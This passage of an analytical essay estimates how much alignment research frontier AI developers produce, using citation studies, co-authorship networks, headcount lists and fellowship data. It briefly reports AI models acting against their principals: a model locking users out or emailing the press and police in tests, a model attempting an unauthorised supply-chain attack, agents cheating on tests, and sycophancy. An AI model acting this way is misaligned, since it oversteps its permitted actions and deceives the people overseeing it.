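A citation shows that a later author knew of a paper and had some reason to mention it. When thousands of people at different institutions cite a paper, it has almost certainly affected what others work on. Citations are better evidence of this influence than a paper count. They are also better evidence than one expert's impression of which research was useful, because they pool the choices of many researchers.

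Company papers in the Strauss data average three and a half times as many citations as university papers. The tendency of company researchers to cite one another is much too small to explain this gap. Gnewuch found that industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded work with only a slight preference, about 2%.

Frontier developers' papers get more citations partly because they are more visible, whatever they contribute to the research. A paper from OpenAI gets press coverage and a large audience on the day it appears, and it may describe a model that millions of people already use. Company teams also have the computing power to show that a method works on a large model, a research contribution that gives others a stronger reason to adopt the method and cite the paper.

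Citations are also a poor measure of where ideas come from. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that their totals don't account for originality, and that universities often establish the basic concepts that companies refine. They give neural networks, reinforcement learning and transformers as examples. The transformer is an odd choice, since Google researchers introduced it in 2017, but the general point is sound. If a university group invents a method and a developer makes it work on a large model, the developer's paper may well receive most of the citations.

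In *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, Chow and Poon tried to measure originality separately from citations, using almost 400,000 papers on AI in general from 2010 to 2021. They gave each paper a disruption index, which is high when later authors cite the paper but ignore the earlier work it drew on. Company papers were more likely than university papers to be in the top tenth for citations. But purely industrial papers had an estimated 7.8% chance of being in the top tenth for disruption, compared with 10.3% for purely academic ones.

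The difference is small, and other evidence points the other way. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) found that industry research was becoming more disruptive as well as more cited. But it also found that purely academic teams wrote less conventional papers, which it treated as a sign of novelty. The disagreement over disruption suggests that the index is sensitive to how it is applied, and neither study looked at alignment separately. More importantly, both found that the most cited and the most original research often come from different places.

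The timing of a citation count also matters when papers differ in novelty. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* cites earlier work showing that highly novel papers tend to have few citations at first and later catch up with conventional ones or overtake them. An early count will therefore understate outsiders' influence if they write more of the unconventional papers in alignment too, though there is no direct evidence that they do.

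Ilan Strauss wrote in the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025) that corporate labs "now set the agenda". A footnote limits the claim to applied work and adds that the study doesn't distinguish applied from fundamental research. The claim is plausible for applied work. Developers decide which methods go into the most widely used models, and other researchers then study those methods because they matter in practice. The claim would be much harder to defend for theoretical alignment research, which depends less on access to a large model and which the study didn't count separately.

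Even for applied work, influence over the agenda is different from progress on the problem. A paper can attract thousands of citations because its method is convenient, or because it has a flaw that other people want to fix. For example, training on human feedback is probably one cause of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. Researchers have written a great deal about sycophancy, and their papers normally cite the work that introduced the training method.

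Another approach would be to measure companies' share of the sources that experts cite when they summarise what is known about AI safety. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts an asterisk beside every reference that a for-profit AI company published or for which more than half the authors work at one. Counting the asterisks would give each reference equal weight, so a paper with 13,000 citations would count no more than one with ten. The count would still need some care, because the marked references include product descriptions, such as the French company Mistral AI's model card for one of its small models.

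## Who gets credit when research crosses the boundary

Any count of papers or citations has to deal with joint papers, whose authors work on both sides of the boundary. Joint papers are a large share of frontier developers' conference papers but only a small share of the whole field's. The field's landmark papers may well include a smaller share of joint papers than the rest. The third view is therefore only partly right that joint work is so common, especially among the best-known papers, that a single inside share is misleading.

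### Leading a paper and having an author on it

The conference census ranks organisations by papers led and by any affiliation. The fellowship programme MATS led the most papers (48), followed by Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). The developers do far better when any affiliation counts, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

For the first ranking, a language model chose the one organisation that had probably led each paper. A company qualified only if its own authors had led the work, so a lone Google DeepMind co-author among university researchers wasn't enough. A fellowship programme could qualify even if only the acknowledgements mentioned it. The compilers admit they were deliberately lenient with organisations that aren't companies. Mila got credit for some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored, while Google DeepMind and Anthropic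 got no credit for the same kind of help.

This leniency matters because the top three are close. If a stricter rule removed seven papers from MATS's total and five from Mila's, Google DeepMind would be first. If the lenient rule also applied to companies, Google DeepMind's total could rise towards 107. The order of the top three depends mostly on the rule, so it is not good evidence that nonprofits lead the field.

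Google DeepMind staff worked on 107 papers and led 42 of them, so someone else led the other 65 (61%). Those 42 papers ranked it third, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can have led more than 42. Others must therefore have led at least 32 of OpenAI's papers and nine of Anthropic's. Across the three developers, staff worked on at least 106 of 232 papers (46%) without leading them, and on as many as 190 (82%) if OpenAI and Anthropic led none. These sums count a paper twice if it has authors at two developers, and the lenient rule probably raises them slightly.

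Even 190 papers would be only 8% of the census, so the blurred boundary is a minor problem for measuring research done outside the developers, though it is a serious one for measuring the developers' own output.

### Fellowship programmes

Many of these joint papers come from developers' staff mentoring people who work elsewhere. The best-known programme that arranges this is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security). Its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, estimates that MATS has contributed to about 185 papers, nearly four times the number it led according to the census. Kidd thinks a large amount of safety research comes from nonprofit programmes whose mentors come from other institutions.

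Credit is hard to assign when a research program borrows mentors from other organizations. Suppose an Oxford PhD student writes a paper during a MATS placement, with a mentor from Google DeepMind as the only co-author. The student lists Oxford as an affiliation and thanks MATS in the acknowledgements. The census would probably credit MATS with leading the paper. A network based on the authors' affiliations would link Oxford to Google DeepMind but omit MATS. Strauss and colleagues, who tracked neither Oxford nor MATS, would credit Google DeepMind with half a paper and leave the other half unassigned.

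Developers also run their own programmes. Anthropic launched its Fellows Program in December 2024 as a pilot to speed up safety research and develop new researchers, and called for further applications a year later, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*. A MATS fellow and an Anthropic fellow with the same Anthropic mentor might do almost identical projects, but crediting the host organisation would count the MATS project as outside work and the Anthropic project as inside work.

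Research by fellows in a developer's own programme is reasonably classed as inside work, but counting their papers with those of permanent staff makes the company's research team look larger than it is. Fellows are there for a fixed term and may take what they've learned to a university or nonprofit.

### Who connects the field

*What holds AI safety together?*, the PhD students' co-authorship study, examined joint work directly. It covered 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, written by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The students mapped one network of people and another of institutions.

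In the network of people, each pair of authors on a paper with n authors gets a link of weight 1/√(n − 1), so links are weaker on papers with more authors. The weight is 1 for two authors, 0.5 for five and 0.2 for 26. In the network of institutions, a paper with p authors at one place and q at another adds ln(1 + pq) to the link between them. Ten authors split five and five add about 3.3, while ten split nine and one add about 2.3. The students reasoned that a collaboration is stronger if more people on each side take part.

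They then calculated how central each person and institution was. For people they used betweenness, which measures how often someone is on the shortest chain of co-authors linking two other people in the network. Someone with high betweenness connects groups that would otherwise be far apart. For institutions they used eigenvector centrality, which is high for an institution with strong links to other well-connected institutions.

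The three institutions with the most papers in the sample were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but elite universities ranked highest for centrality and the developers ranked much lower. A paper written entirely at one company creates no link between institutions, so it adds nothing to the company's centrality, however important the paper is. The low ranking is therefore a poor measure of the developers' influence, but it is good evidence that they produce much of their best-known work alone. That is some evidence against the third view, because the students chose papers that practitioners regard as the canon, where joint work should be most visible if it dominates the best-known research.

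The students also report an assortativity of 0.087, where 1 would mean that institutions link only to others of the same type and about 0 that type makes no difference. This low figure is compatible with the finding that developers are insular, because it covers only the links that exist. A developer can have few outside partners for its size and still choose them from universities and nonprofits.

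Authors with several affiliations make up less than 10% of the 1,815 authors but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. These two figures can't both be right if that group is the top quarter of all authors. A quarter would be about 454 people, and 60% of them would be about 272, but fewer than 182 authors have several affiliations.

The likely explanation is that most authors have a betweenness of zero. Someone with a single paper in the sample can't be a bridge, because their co-authors are all linked to one another already. If more than three quarters of authors score zero, "above the 75th percentile" means any score above zero, which would be about 300 people at most.

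The students identified these authors by comparing affiliations across papers, so an author needs at least two papers to qualify, the same minimum needed to have any betweenness. Prolific authors therefore have an advantage on both measures, which makes the result less striking. The students say the pattern holds at every threshold, which is reassuring, but a fairer test would compare the authors they identified with others who have written as many papers.

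### A small, hand-picked sample

The students built the sample by hand, starting with landmark papers, adding others they found through social media, forums and Google Scholar, and comparing the result with four expert reading lists. When they posted their findings on LessWrong to ask for corrections, several readers objected to the sample. One, josh l, thought that 200 papers was a narrow base and that the choice reflected what a particular community treats as its canon. josh l also pointed out that about 5,000 papers cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", one of the papers in the sample. Kidd suggested adding everything listed by MATS and similar programmes, which would bring the total to between 400 and 500.

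Anna Thieser, one of the students, replied that every sample of this kind is opinionated and asked which people or institutions would balance it. The students agreed that a larger and less selective sample would be an important check. They had avoided keyword searches because they feared distorting the picture of such a fragmented field. They had also considered using citations, but couldn't find a convincing way to allow for a paper's age, and a citation can mean approval or disagreement. Co-authorship is easier to interpret, and they wanted to study collaboration rather than influence.

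This is a reasonable defence of a study of the canon, but a hand-picked sample like this one can't be used to estimate the share of alignment research produced inside frontier AI developers.

Kidd's other criticism, which may be more damaging, is that universities will look central if fellows list their graduate programmes as affiliations, even when a fellowship programme arranged the collaboration. Kidd runs such a programme, so he has an interest in seeing it credited, but the students accepted the point and planned to check how often this happened.

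Other research also suggests that a few people or papers connect different parts of the field. Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers were responsible for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics research. They studied a different boundary, but their sample of 6,442 papers is much larger. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a conference paper from August 2026, concludes that people with "hybrid credentials" connect the academic and commercial parts of AI safety. Like the students' project, it uses a hand-picked sample and describes the field as a trading zone, so it is probably a later product of that project and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

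### Little co-authorship, many joint papers

Strauss and colleagues found "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the five companies and six universities they studied, whereas the census found developers' staff on many papers led by others. Several differences between the studies explain most of this apparent conflict.

The most important difference is which collaborations each study counts. A Google DeepMind paper with authors from Mila or Oxford is joint work in the census, but it isn't co-authorship between the two groups that Strauss and colleagues compared. Their totals suggest plenty of collaboration with people elsewhere, who account for roughly a third of the authorship of company papers and 45% for university papers.

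Those totals are also a poor way to find papers with authors in both groups. The 383 company papers and 795 university papers add up to 1,178, the number of safety papers in the study. If joint papers counted once in the total but towards both groups, the sum would be higher than the total. Either the study contains no joint papers, which is hard to believe and doesn't fit its own wording, or it assigned each one to a single group or entered it twice. The finding of little co-authorship may still be correct, but nobody can check it from these numbers.

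Strauss and colleagues also gave each author only one affiliation. If an author listed several, they chose one of the eleven institutions in the study where possible. A person who works at both the nonprofit Redwood Research and UC Berkeley would count only for Berkeley. A professor who also works at a developer would count in only one of the two groups.

Universities also publish far more than developers, so joint papers that make up half of a developer's output may be a small percentage of what universities write. Timing could matter too, because the data in Strauss and colleagues end in March 2025, a few months after Anthropic launched its fellowship, while about three quarters of the census papers come from the 2025 and 2026 conferences.

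Finally, researchers who change jobs can connect two groups that have never written a paper together. Strauss and colleagues note that academics constantly move to company labs and back, and the PhD students found that most authors with several affiliations had moved in mid-career. Someone who writes one paper at Stanford and the next at OpenAI links two sets of co-authors in the students' network, even if everyone on the first paper worked at Stanford and everyone on the second at OpenAI. A field could therefore be well connected even if every paper were written entirely inside or entirely outside the frontier developers.

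### Credit for real papers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to look for ways of training out faults such as deception and sycophancy. They did the work during the Anthropic Fellows Program and published it on Anthropic's website in 2026. If fellows count as Anthropic's staff, the paper is entirely inside work. If they count as outsiders, the inside share is the fraction of the three authors who were permanent employees, and counting only the first author would presumably make the whole paper outside work.

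Credit for ideas is harder to assign. The authors paid 28 experienced safety researchers $150 an hour for 30 proposals, which they tested against the agents' methods. Most of these researchers were probably outside the frontier developers, since the paper notes that developers' own researchers might have come up with stronger ideas. They aren't listed as authors. Most of the ideas came from the agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and wrote up 1,601 proposed methods as short papers. There is no agreed rule for crediting the agents' ideas. Credit could go to the company that built the model or to the people who ran it, and these would be different groups if an outside team paid to use the same model.

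Jan Hendrik Kirchner is the last author, a position that in machine learning usually goes to the supervisor. Anthropic's clearest contribution was its models. It supplied the agents and let the authors train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of the company's alignment training. Outsiders can pay to use the finished model but can't normally get such an early version. Most of the other models in the experiments were small open ones from several organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, and these organisations get no credit under any counting rule.

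Strauss and colleagues' own 2025 paper is a useful contrast because its authors, idea and funding all came from outside the developers, although it is a study of safety research and not an alignment experiment. All four authors belonged to the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit, and some also had posts at University College London or the publisher O'Reilly Media. Three foundations paid for the work. Its conclusions are critical of developers.

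The study still relied on developers' models. The team used OpenAI's models to help identify safety papers and to sort them by topic, and used Anthropic's Claude to estimate how many testing papers dealt with products already in use. An error or bias in those models could have affected the results. The team could have used a different model or sorted the papers by hand, though that would have taken more work.

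| Credit for | Chen and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Inside if fellows count as staff | Outside |
| Ideas | Mixed, and many came from an AI model | Outside |
| Supervision | Probably inside | Outside |
| Funding | Probably inside | Outside |
| Models | Mostly inside, some irreplaceable | Inside, but replaceable |

The last row suggests that a developer deserves substantial credit for model access if the research would have been impossible without something only that developer could provide. A developer that sells access to a model with several competitors deserves less credit, much like a company that sells microscopes. If developers received a share of the credit for every paper that used a commercial model, nearly all alignment research would soon count as inside work, and the distinction between inside and outside would no longer be useful.

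Joint work between two developers raises a different problem. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each assessed the alignment of the other's models. This counts as inside work under any rule, but neither company was assessing its own models.

### Grants and job moves

Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers in the census. That is more papers than have an author at Google DeepMind, and about a fifth of the papers with a known link to any safety organisation or funder. The next most frequent philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with eight.

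An acknowledgement shows that a funder gave something but not how much, so a travel grant and three years of salary look the same. Acknowledgements also miss most of what developers spend, because employees don't list their wages as funding. Counting acknowledgements therefore overstates philanthropy's importance relative to that of companies.

Mentoring and free computing power are even easier to overlook. The census compilers warn that they could have missed a mentor credited deep in an appendix. Some of the papers with no author from a developer probably had a developer's help.

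Affiliations can also be out of date by the time a paper appears. A researcher who does the work at a university and then joins Anthropic may list the university, Anthropic or both. If people tend to list their new employer, and more of them join developers than leave, an any-affiliation count will overstate the inside share. Fellows who list their university instead of a developer's programme cause the opposite error. It isn't clear which error is larger. Conferences could remove much of the uncertainty by asking authors where they did the work as well as where they work now.

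### Which rule to use

Any-affiliation counting is enough to show how often developers take part in research, but fractional counting by author better shows who does the work, provided that fellows are counted separately. Classifying fellows as outside rather than inside could change a paper like Chen and colleagues' from entirely inside to mostly outside.

Primary-organisation counts can show who directs projects, but only if companies and nonprofits are judged by the same test. The census would be more useful here if its compilers published strict and lenient versions, each applied to every organisation.

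Three figures describe the field better than one. In the census, the three developers led between 2% and 5% of safety papers, and their staff contributed to another 5% to 8% that others led. The remaining 90% or so had no author at any of the three. The ranges are wide because it is uncertain how many papers OpenAI and Anthropic led. Even so, joint work is at least about as common as work the developers lead, and may be several times more common.

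A funder couldn't use any of these figures to work out how much research would stop if developers withdrew their help. That depends on which mentors, grants and models the researchers could replace, which a count of authors does little to show. People who want independent evidence about a particular model need a stricter test than any of the counting rules. They would need to exclude papers with an author, fellow or grant from the company that made the model, and check whether the company had any control over what the researchers could publish.

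## Where alignment researchers work

Most alignment researchers seem to work outside the frontier developers, but the evidence on people is much rougher than the evidence on papers. In the most detailed public list of safety organisations, 14% of technical researchers work at frontier developers. That share can fall to 7% or rise to 41% if a few doubtful numbers on the list are replaced with other plausible ones.

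### A list built from team pages

One person compiled the list in 2022 and updated it in September 2025. The total for technical AI safety, which includes alignment, interpretability, AI security and tests of dangerous capabilities, was about 300 full-time equivalents in the first version and 620 in the second. The curve the compiler fitted to the updated figures for 2010 to 2025 grows by 21% a year. An increase from 300 to 620 in three years would be growth of 27% a year, but the two versions don't cover the same people, because the 2022 total included about 80 independent researchers, academics and programme participants from outside the named organisations and the 2025 list has no such entry.

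The compiler found organisations through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and then visited their websites. Each headcount is an informed guess based on the organisation's team page, its staff's LinkedIn profiles and its publications. For developers, the compiler relied partly on research agendas and published work. A company team that publishes little will therefore look small, so the developers' headcounts aren't fully independent of the paper counts.

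Grouping the active organisations by type gives this split:

| Type | Largest entries | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5 | 90 | 14% |
| Universities | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, David Krueger's group 15 | 131 | 21% |
| Government bodies | UK AI Security Institute 50 | 51 | 8% |
| Other companies | Goodfire 29, Conjecture 10 | 73 | 12% |
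| Nonprofits and independents | Apart Research 50, METR 31, MATS 20 | 279 | 45% |
| **Total** | | 624 | 100% |

(The entries add up to 624, slightly more than the published total of 620.)

Leaving out Meta hardly changes the inside share, since the other three developers have 85 people, which is still 14%. Errors in the outside count also have little effect. Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research hackathons, is mistakenly listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Dropping the larger entry raises the inside share to 15%. Apart, MATS and two other nonprofits on the list, which together have 98 people, mainly run programmes or workspaces for other researchers. Leaving out all four would raise the share to 17%.

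The university figure looks far too low. Universities write most of the papers, yet the list has fewer than half as many people at universities as at nonprofits. This is probably because the list covers organisations known for safety work, while the conference census includes 804 safety papers from 2026 with no detectable link to any such organisation. If each of those papers took half a person-year, they would add about 400 FTEs, nearly all outside frontier developers, and the developers' share would fall to 9%.

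### How many people the list misses

Some readers of the list were surprised at how few people it counted at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. The compiler agreed that the numbers might be too low, partly because many employees work on safety only some of the time.

A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said that the center had about 18 technical FTEs, not 10, and that many Chinese groups were missing from the estimates. Another reader noticed that each update had raised the estimates for past years as well as the present, and inferred that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher. The compiler attributed some of the upward revisions to a change of method.

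Newer figures suggest that the developers' numbers are too low, at least if safety is defined broadly. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who sits on OpenAI's board, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that about 200 people work on safety there, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). That is 13 times the list's figure. The 200 include an alignment team and people who build guardrails, run evaluations, prepare for catastrophic risks, investigate incidents or write the rules for how OpenAI's models should behave.

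Only part of that is alignment research, but the list counts similar work in full when outsiders do it. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute account for 100 of its outside FTEs, all listed under evaluations. Someone who tests models at METR counts as a safety researcher, while someone with much the same job on OpenAI's safety systems team probably doesn't. Applying the same rule to both groups would remove many outsiders or add many insiders.

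The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) made a rough count of the people focused on AI safety at several companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the total as roughly 373 full-time staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. Mentat notes that Olson's count doesn't define a safety role, and that xAI reportedly had only two or three such people. If OpenAI accounts for 200 of the 373, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them, compared with 70 on the list. Neither company seems to have published its own figure.

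The inside share depends on which of these corrections to accept:

| Assumption | Inside | Total | Inside share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list as it stands | 90 | 624 | 14% |
| True total twice as large, with everyone missing on the outside | 90 | 1,248 | 7% |
| Developer teams three times as large | 270 | 804 | 34% |
| The same, with university groups 1.8 times as large | 270 | 909 | 30% |
| Olson's 373 for developers, outside as listed | 373 | 907 | 41% |
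| Olson's 373, with outside policy and governance staff added | 373 | 1,376 | 27% |

The 41% figure is based on a broad count of company staff and a narrow count of everyone else. The last row is a fairer comparison. If policy roles count at OpenAI, they should count elsewhere too, and the compiler's separate list of non-technical safety work has 489 people, about 470 of them outside the developers.

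Outsiders are the majority in every row. The developers would need 534 people to reach half, six times the number on the list. They might reach that under the broadest definition. Mentat mentions a report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026, and if its safety staff grew in proportion, the developers would have about 570 people. But the 534 outsiders are a 2025 figure, and their number has surely grown too.

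A headcount supports the view that outsiders do most of the research, but like a paper count, it gives everyone equal weight. On the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers post their work, the compiler found that in 2022, for every 100 people who posted once in six months, about 20 posted twice and eight posted three times. Price's law, a rule of thumb, implies even more concentration, with half the work produced by the square root of the number of contributors, or 25 people in a field of 624. If most of those 25 worked for developers, the developers could be producing the most important research with 14% of the people. Nobody has shown this, but a headcount can't rule it out.

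### Why the list can't show a trend

The updated list assigns each organisation the same number of safety researchers for every year since it was founded, so Google DeepMind is listed with 30 in 2010, the year it began, and OpenAI with 15 in 2016. One reader who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people in the world then worked on catastrophic risks from AI. The list implies more than 50 for that year, over half of them at DeepMind.

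These backdated figures can't be used to track the inside share over time, because founding dates capture growth through new organisations but not through hiring. Outside research grew mostly through new organisations, and those founded since 2021 have 83% of the outside FTEs. Google DeepMind and OpenAI grew by hiring, so the inside share calculated from these figures falls artificially, from 54% in 2015 to 34% in 2019 and 14% in 2025.

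The 2022 version assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from almost nothing. This gives more believable totals, but the trend is still unreliable. Applied to the 2025 list, the assumption puts about 40% of researchers inside frontier developers in 2019, because DeepMind is older than nearly every other organisation and so has had longer to grow.

Comparing the two versions directly is a little better, since each used information from its own time. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had 10 people each in 2022, together 7% of the 300, and 45 between them in 2025, also 7%. This is weak evidence that the two companies kept pace with the field. The 2022 figures were guesses too, and the compiler had raised each from five to 10 after readers commented.

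### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is the largest single employer on the list, ahead of Anthropic. Its listed figure of 50 may still be too low, because the institute reports more than 100 technical staff in addition to its policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the institute's whole workforce at roughly 100, so one of the two figures is probably imprecise. Counting 100 technical staff would raise the government share of the list from 8% to 15% and lower the inside share to 13%.

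For alignment in the narrow sense, though, 50 could be too high, because alignment and control are only two of the institute's seven main research areas. The others include cyber attacks, the safeguards on released models, and AI's influence on people's opinions.

Paper counts are a poor measure of the AI Security Institute's output, because it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The New York Times. It also releases free software for testing models and works directly on new models. In October 2026 the institute published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents on recent models list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by its American counterpart.

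The British institute's US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the British institute had more than three times as many staff, so CAISSI would have about 30 people if the British institute has 100. The two also differ widely in funding. The British institute has £66 million a year, and the government plans to invest another £120 million in it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

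Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the American center's funding, while *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts it at about eight times. Both figures are reasonable, because the center gets $10 million a year from Congress and Transformer also counted half of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

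CAISSI adds little to the alignment research done outside companies. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a remit centred on security and on risks such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons, though its researchers have also written about AI agents that cheat on tests. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the center had seen departures and had no permanent leader. The office has about 30 staff, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House.

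ABC News also wrote, with slight exaggeration, that the center had stopped publishing its research. Transformer reported that the center stopped publishing reports on models in June 2026, but NIST has since posted draft guidance on evaluations and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August.

### Where new researchers go

Fellowship programmes may be the field's largest source of new researchers. Between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows were due to complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. If an average placement is equivalent to three months of full-time work, they would contribute 500 to 625 FTEs over the year, about as much as everyone on the 2025 list combined. Some fellows are students who may already be on the list under a university. But the list includes only 20 people at MATS, apparently its staff without the fellows.

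MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded an organisation in the field. A compilation of results from several programmes also gave a figure of about 80%, though its author doubted the number was reliable. MATS is prestigious and very selective, so its alumni probably do better than most.

If the 80% rate held for all 2026 fellows, at least 1,600 people would join the field in a single year, more than twice the 620 on the list. Either most programmes place a much smaller share of their fellows than MATS does, or the field is much larger than the list, and probably both. Employers say they have too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they prefer to hire people who can already work independently. That should limit the number of new fellows who find permanent jobs.

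The 80% also combines every kind of employer, so it doesn't show what share of people work at frontier developers. The founders are more informative, because nearly all of them will have created jobs outside those developers. Apollo Research, which has 19 people on the list, came out of MATS. The programmes can therefore add to the number of researchers outside developers even when the mentors work for developers.

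There doesn't seem to be a representative survey of alignment researchers by employer, and as of April 2026 nobody had published a reliable count of the whole field for that year. Job advertisements are a poor substitute. In one analysis of the job board run by 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, nearly half of the posts at AI companies asked for information security skills. Those jobs improve safety by helping to prevent model theft, but few involve research on how models behave.

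### Moves in both directions

Researchers often move between developers and outside organisations. Paul Christiano led OpenAI's work on aligning its models, later worked at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and is now head of AI safety at CAISSI. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, the chief scientist and research director of the UK's AI Security Institute, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before becoming the institute's chief technology officer. In September 2026 she became its vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

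Such moves often mean a large pay cut. The New York Times reported that staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, and that many had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty". The phrase suggests they may not stay permanently.

Past work for a developer can also be an obstacle. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of the American center after four days. Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

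Other researchers have moved into frontier developers. Neel Nanda was working independently in 2022 and went on to lead Google DeepMind's team on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Sam Bowman's alignment group at New York University, which had five people on the list, closed in 2024, by which time Bowman had moved to Anthropic. A university can lose a whole group when one professor leaves, because the group's students and grants depend on that person.

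Some of the best-known moves have been from one developer to another, which doesn't change the share of alignment researchers who work inside developers. Former OpenAI safety staff helped found Anthropic, and John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, joined it in August 2024. OpenAI's superalignment team, set up to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, had about 20 members in 2023. Both of its leaders resigned in 2024, and the company then disbanded the team less than a year after it began (Fortune, 2024). Kolter testified that other teams at OpenAI now do some of the team's research, so the number of alignment researchers there probably fell by fewer than 20.

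This movement gives the third view some support. It also makes a headcount unstable, because the field is so small. If a developer hired all 31 of METR's researchers, the inside share on the 2025 list would rise from 14% to 19%, even though the same people would be doing the research.

These examples can't show which direction is more common, because they involve prominent people whose moves made the news. A better test would be to take everyone who wrote a safety paper in, say, 2022 and record where they work now. The conference census already lists who wrote 48 papers from that year.

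## What developers do not publish, and what they leave to others

Counts of papers and citations cover only what developers release, and the most detailed headcount also relied partly on publications. Developers never publish some of their safety research, publish some of it late, and publish some where databases miss it, so their measured share is too low. Correcting for this could plausibly double their share of papers, from about a tenth to a fifth, but they would have to be keeping an extraordinary amount secret to be doing most of the research.

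### Published where databases miss it

Anthropic is the hardest developer to track through databases, since OpenAlex has none of its papers. Strauss and colleagues collected them from the company's website but didn't do the same for Meta, and they acknowledge that the omission probably understates the companies' impact. They also left out system cards, which sometimes contain new findings. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On closed-door AI safety research* noted that Anthropic used the Claude 4 system card to report that, in tests involving serious wrongdoing by a user, the model sometimes locked the user out of a system or emailed the press and law enforcement.

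Anthropic describes its Alignment Science Blog as a place for notes and early findings that don't warrant a full publication. The blog had 78 entries by July 2026, including 11 from 2024 and 37 from 2025. A few are announcements, and some also appeared on the company's main research page. Adding all 78 to the conference census, as if each were a missing paper, would still raise the three developers' share only from 10% to 13%.

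### The apparent fall in Anthropic's safety research

Leaving out a blog can do more to distort a trend. In January 2026 Lennart Finke published *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, the analysis of developers' posts and papers mentioned earlier. Finke gave each title to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted an item as safety research if it was more likely than not to be about safety, then fitted a curve to each company's share over time. OpenAI's share was rising, Google DeepMind's was rising slightly, and Anthropic's was clearly falling. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dated from 2023.

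The fall coincides with the growth of the blog that Finke's program didn't search. If only half of the blog's 37 entries from 2025 were missing, the sample would lack about 18 items, nearly all about safety and all from the final year. Finke collected only 86 Anthropic posts in total. When a reader pointed out the gap, Finke agreed that the analysis needed a second version. Finke had already suggested another innocent explanation, that the people building products such as Claude Code had started to post more.

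Even a real fall in safety's share of Anthropic's research wouldn't show that the company was contributing less to the field. Suppose a company publishes 20 items one year, 10 of them on safety, and 100 items a few years later, 30 of them on safety. Safety's share has fallen from 50% to 30%, but the number of safety items has tripled.

Another commenter thought public data couldn't answer Finke's question, because developers publish little of their work on making language models more capable. Finke expected to see at least the successful results after about six months. The commenter replied that developers rarely share research that improves their best models. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its research than it would at a company that publishes only about language models.

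This is probably right, and it's a serious problem for Finke's percentages. It doesn't affect the inside share of alignment research, though, because neither the developers' total nor the field's includes capabilities research. The inside share depends on how much safety research the developers hold back.

### Research that developers hold back

OpenAI seems to leave much of its safety work unpublished. Calvin French-Owen, who left the company in 2025 after just over a year, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons, and that most of their work "isn't published".

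*On closed-door AI safety research* collects several other accounts. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company publishes most of its work on risks to human survival, but that colleagues might have a harder time doing so. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said that approval had become harder to get over the years, especially for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution.

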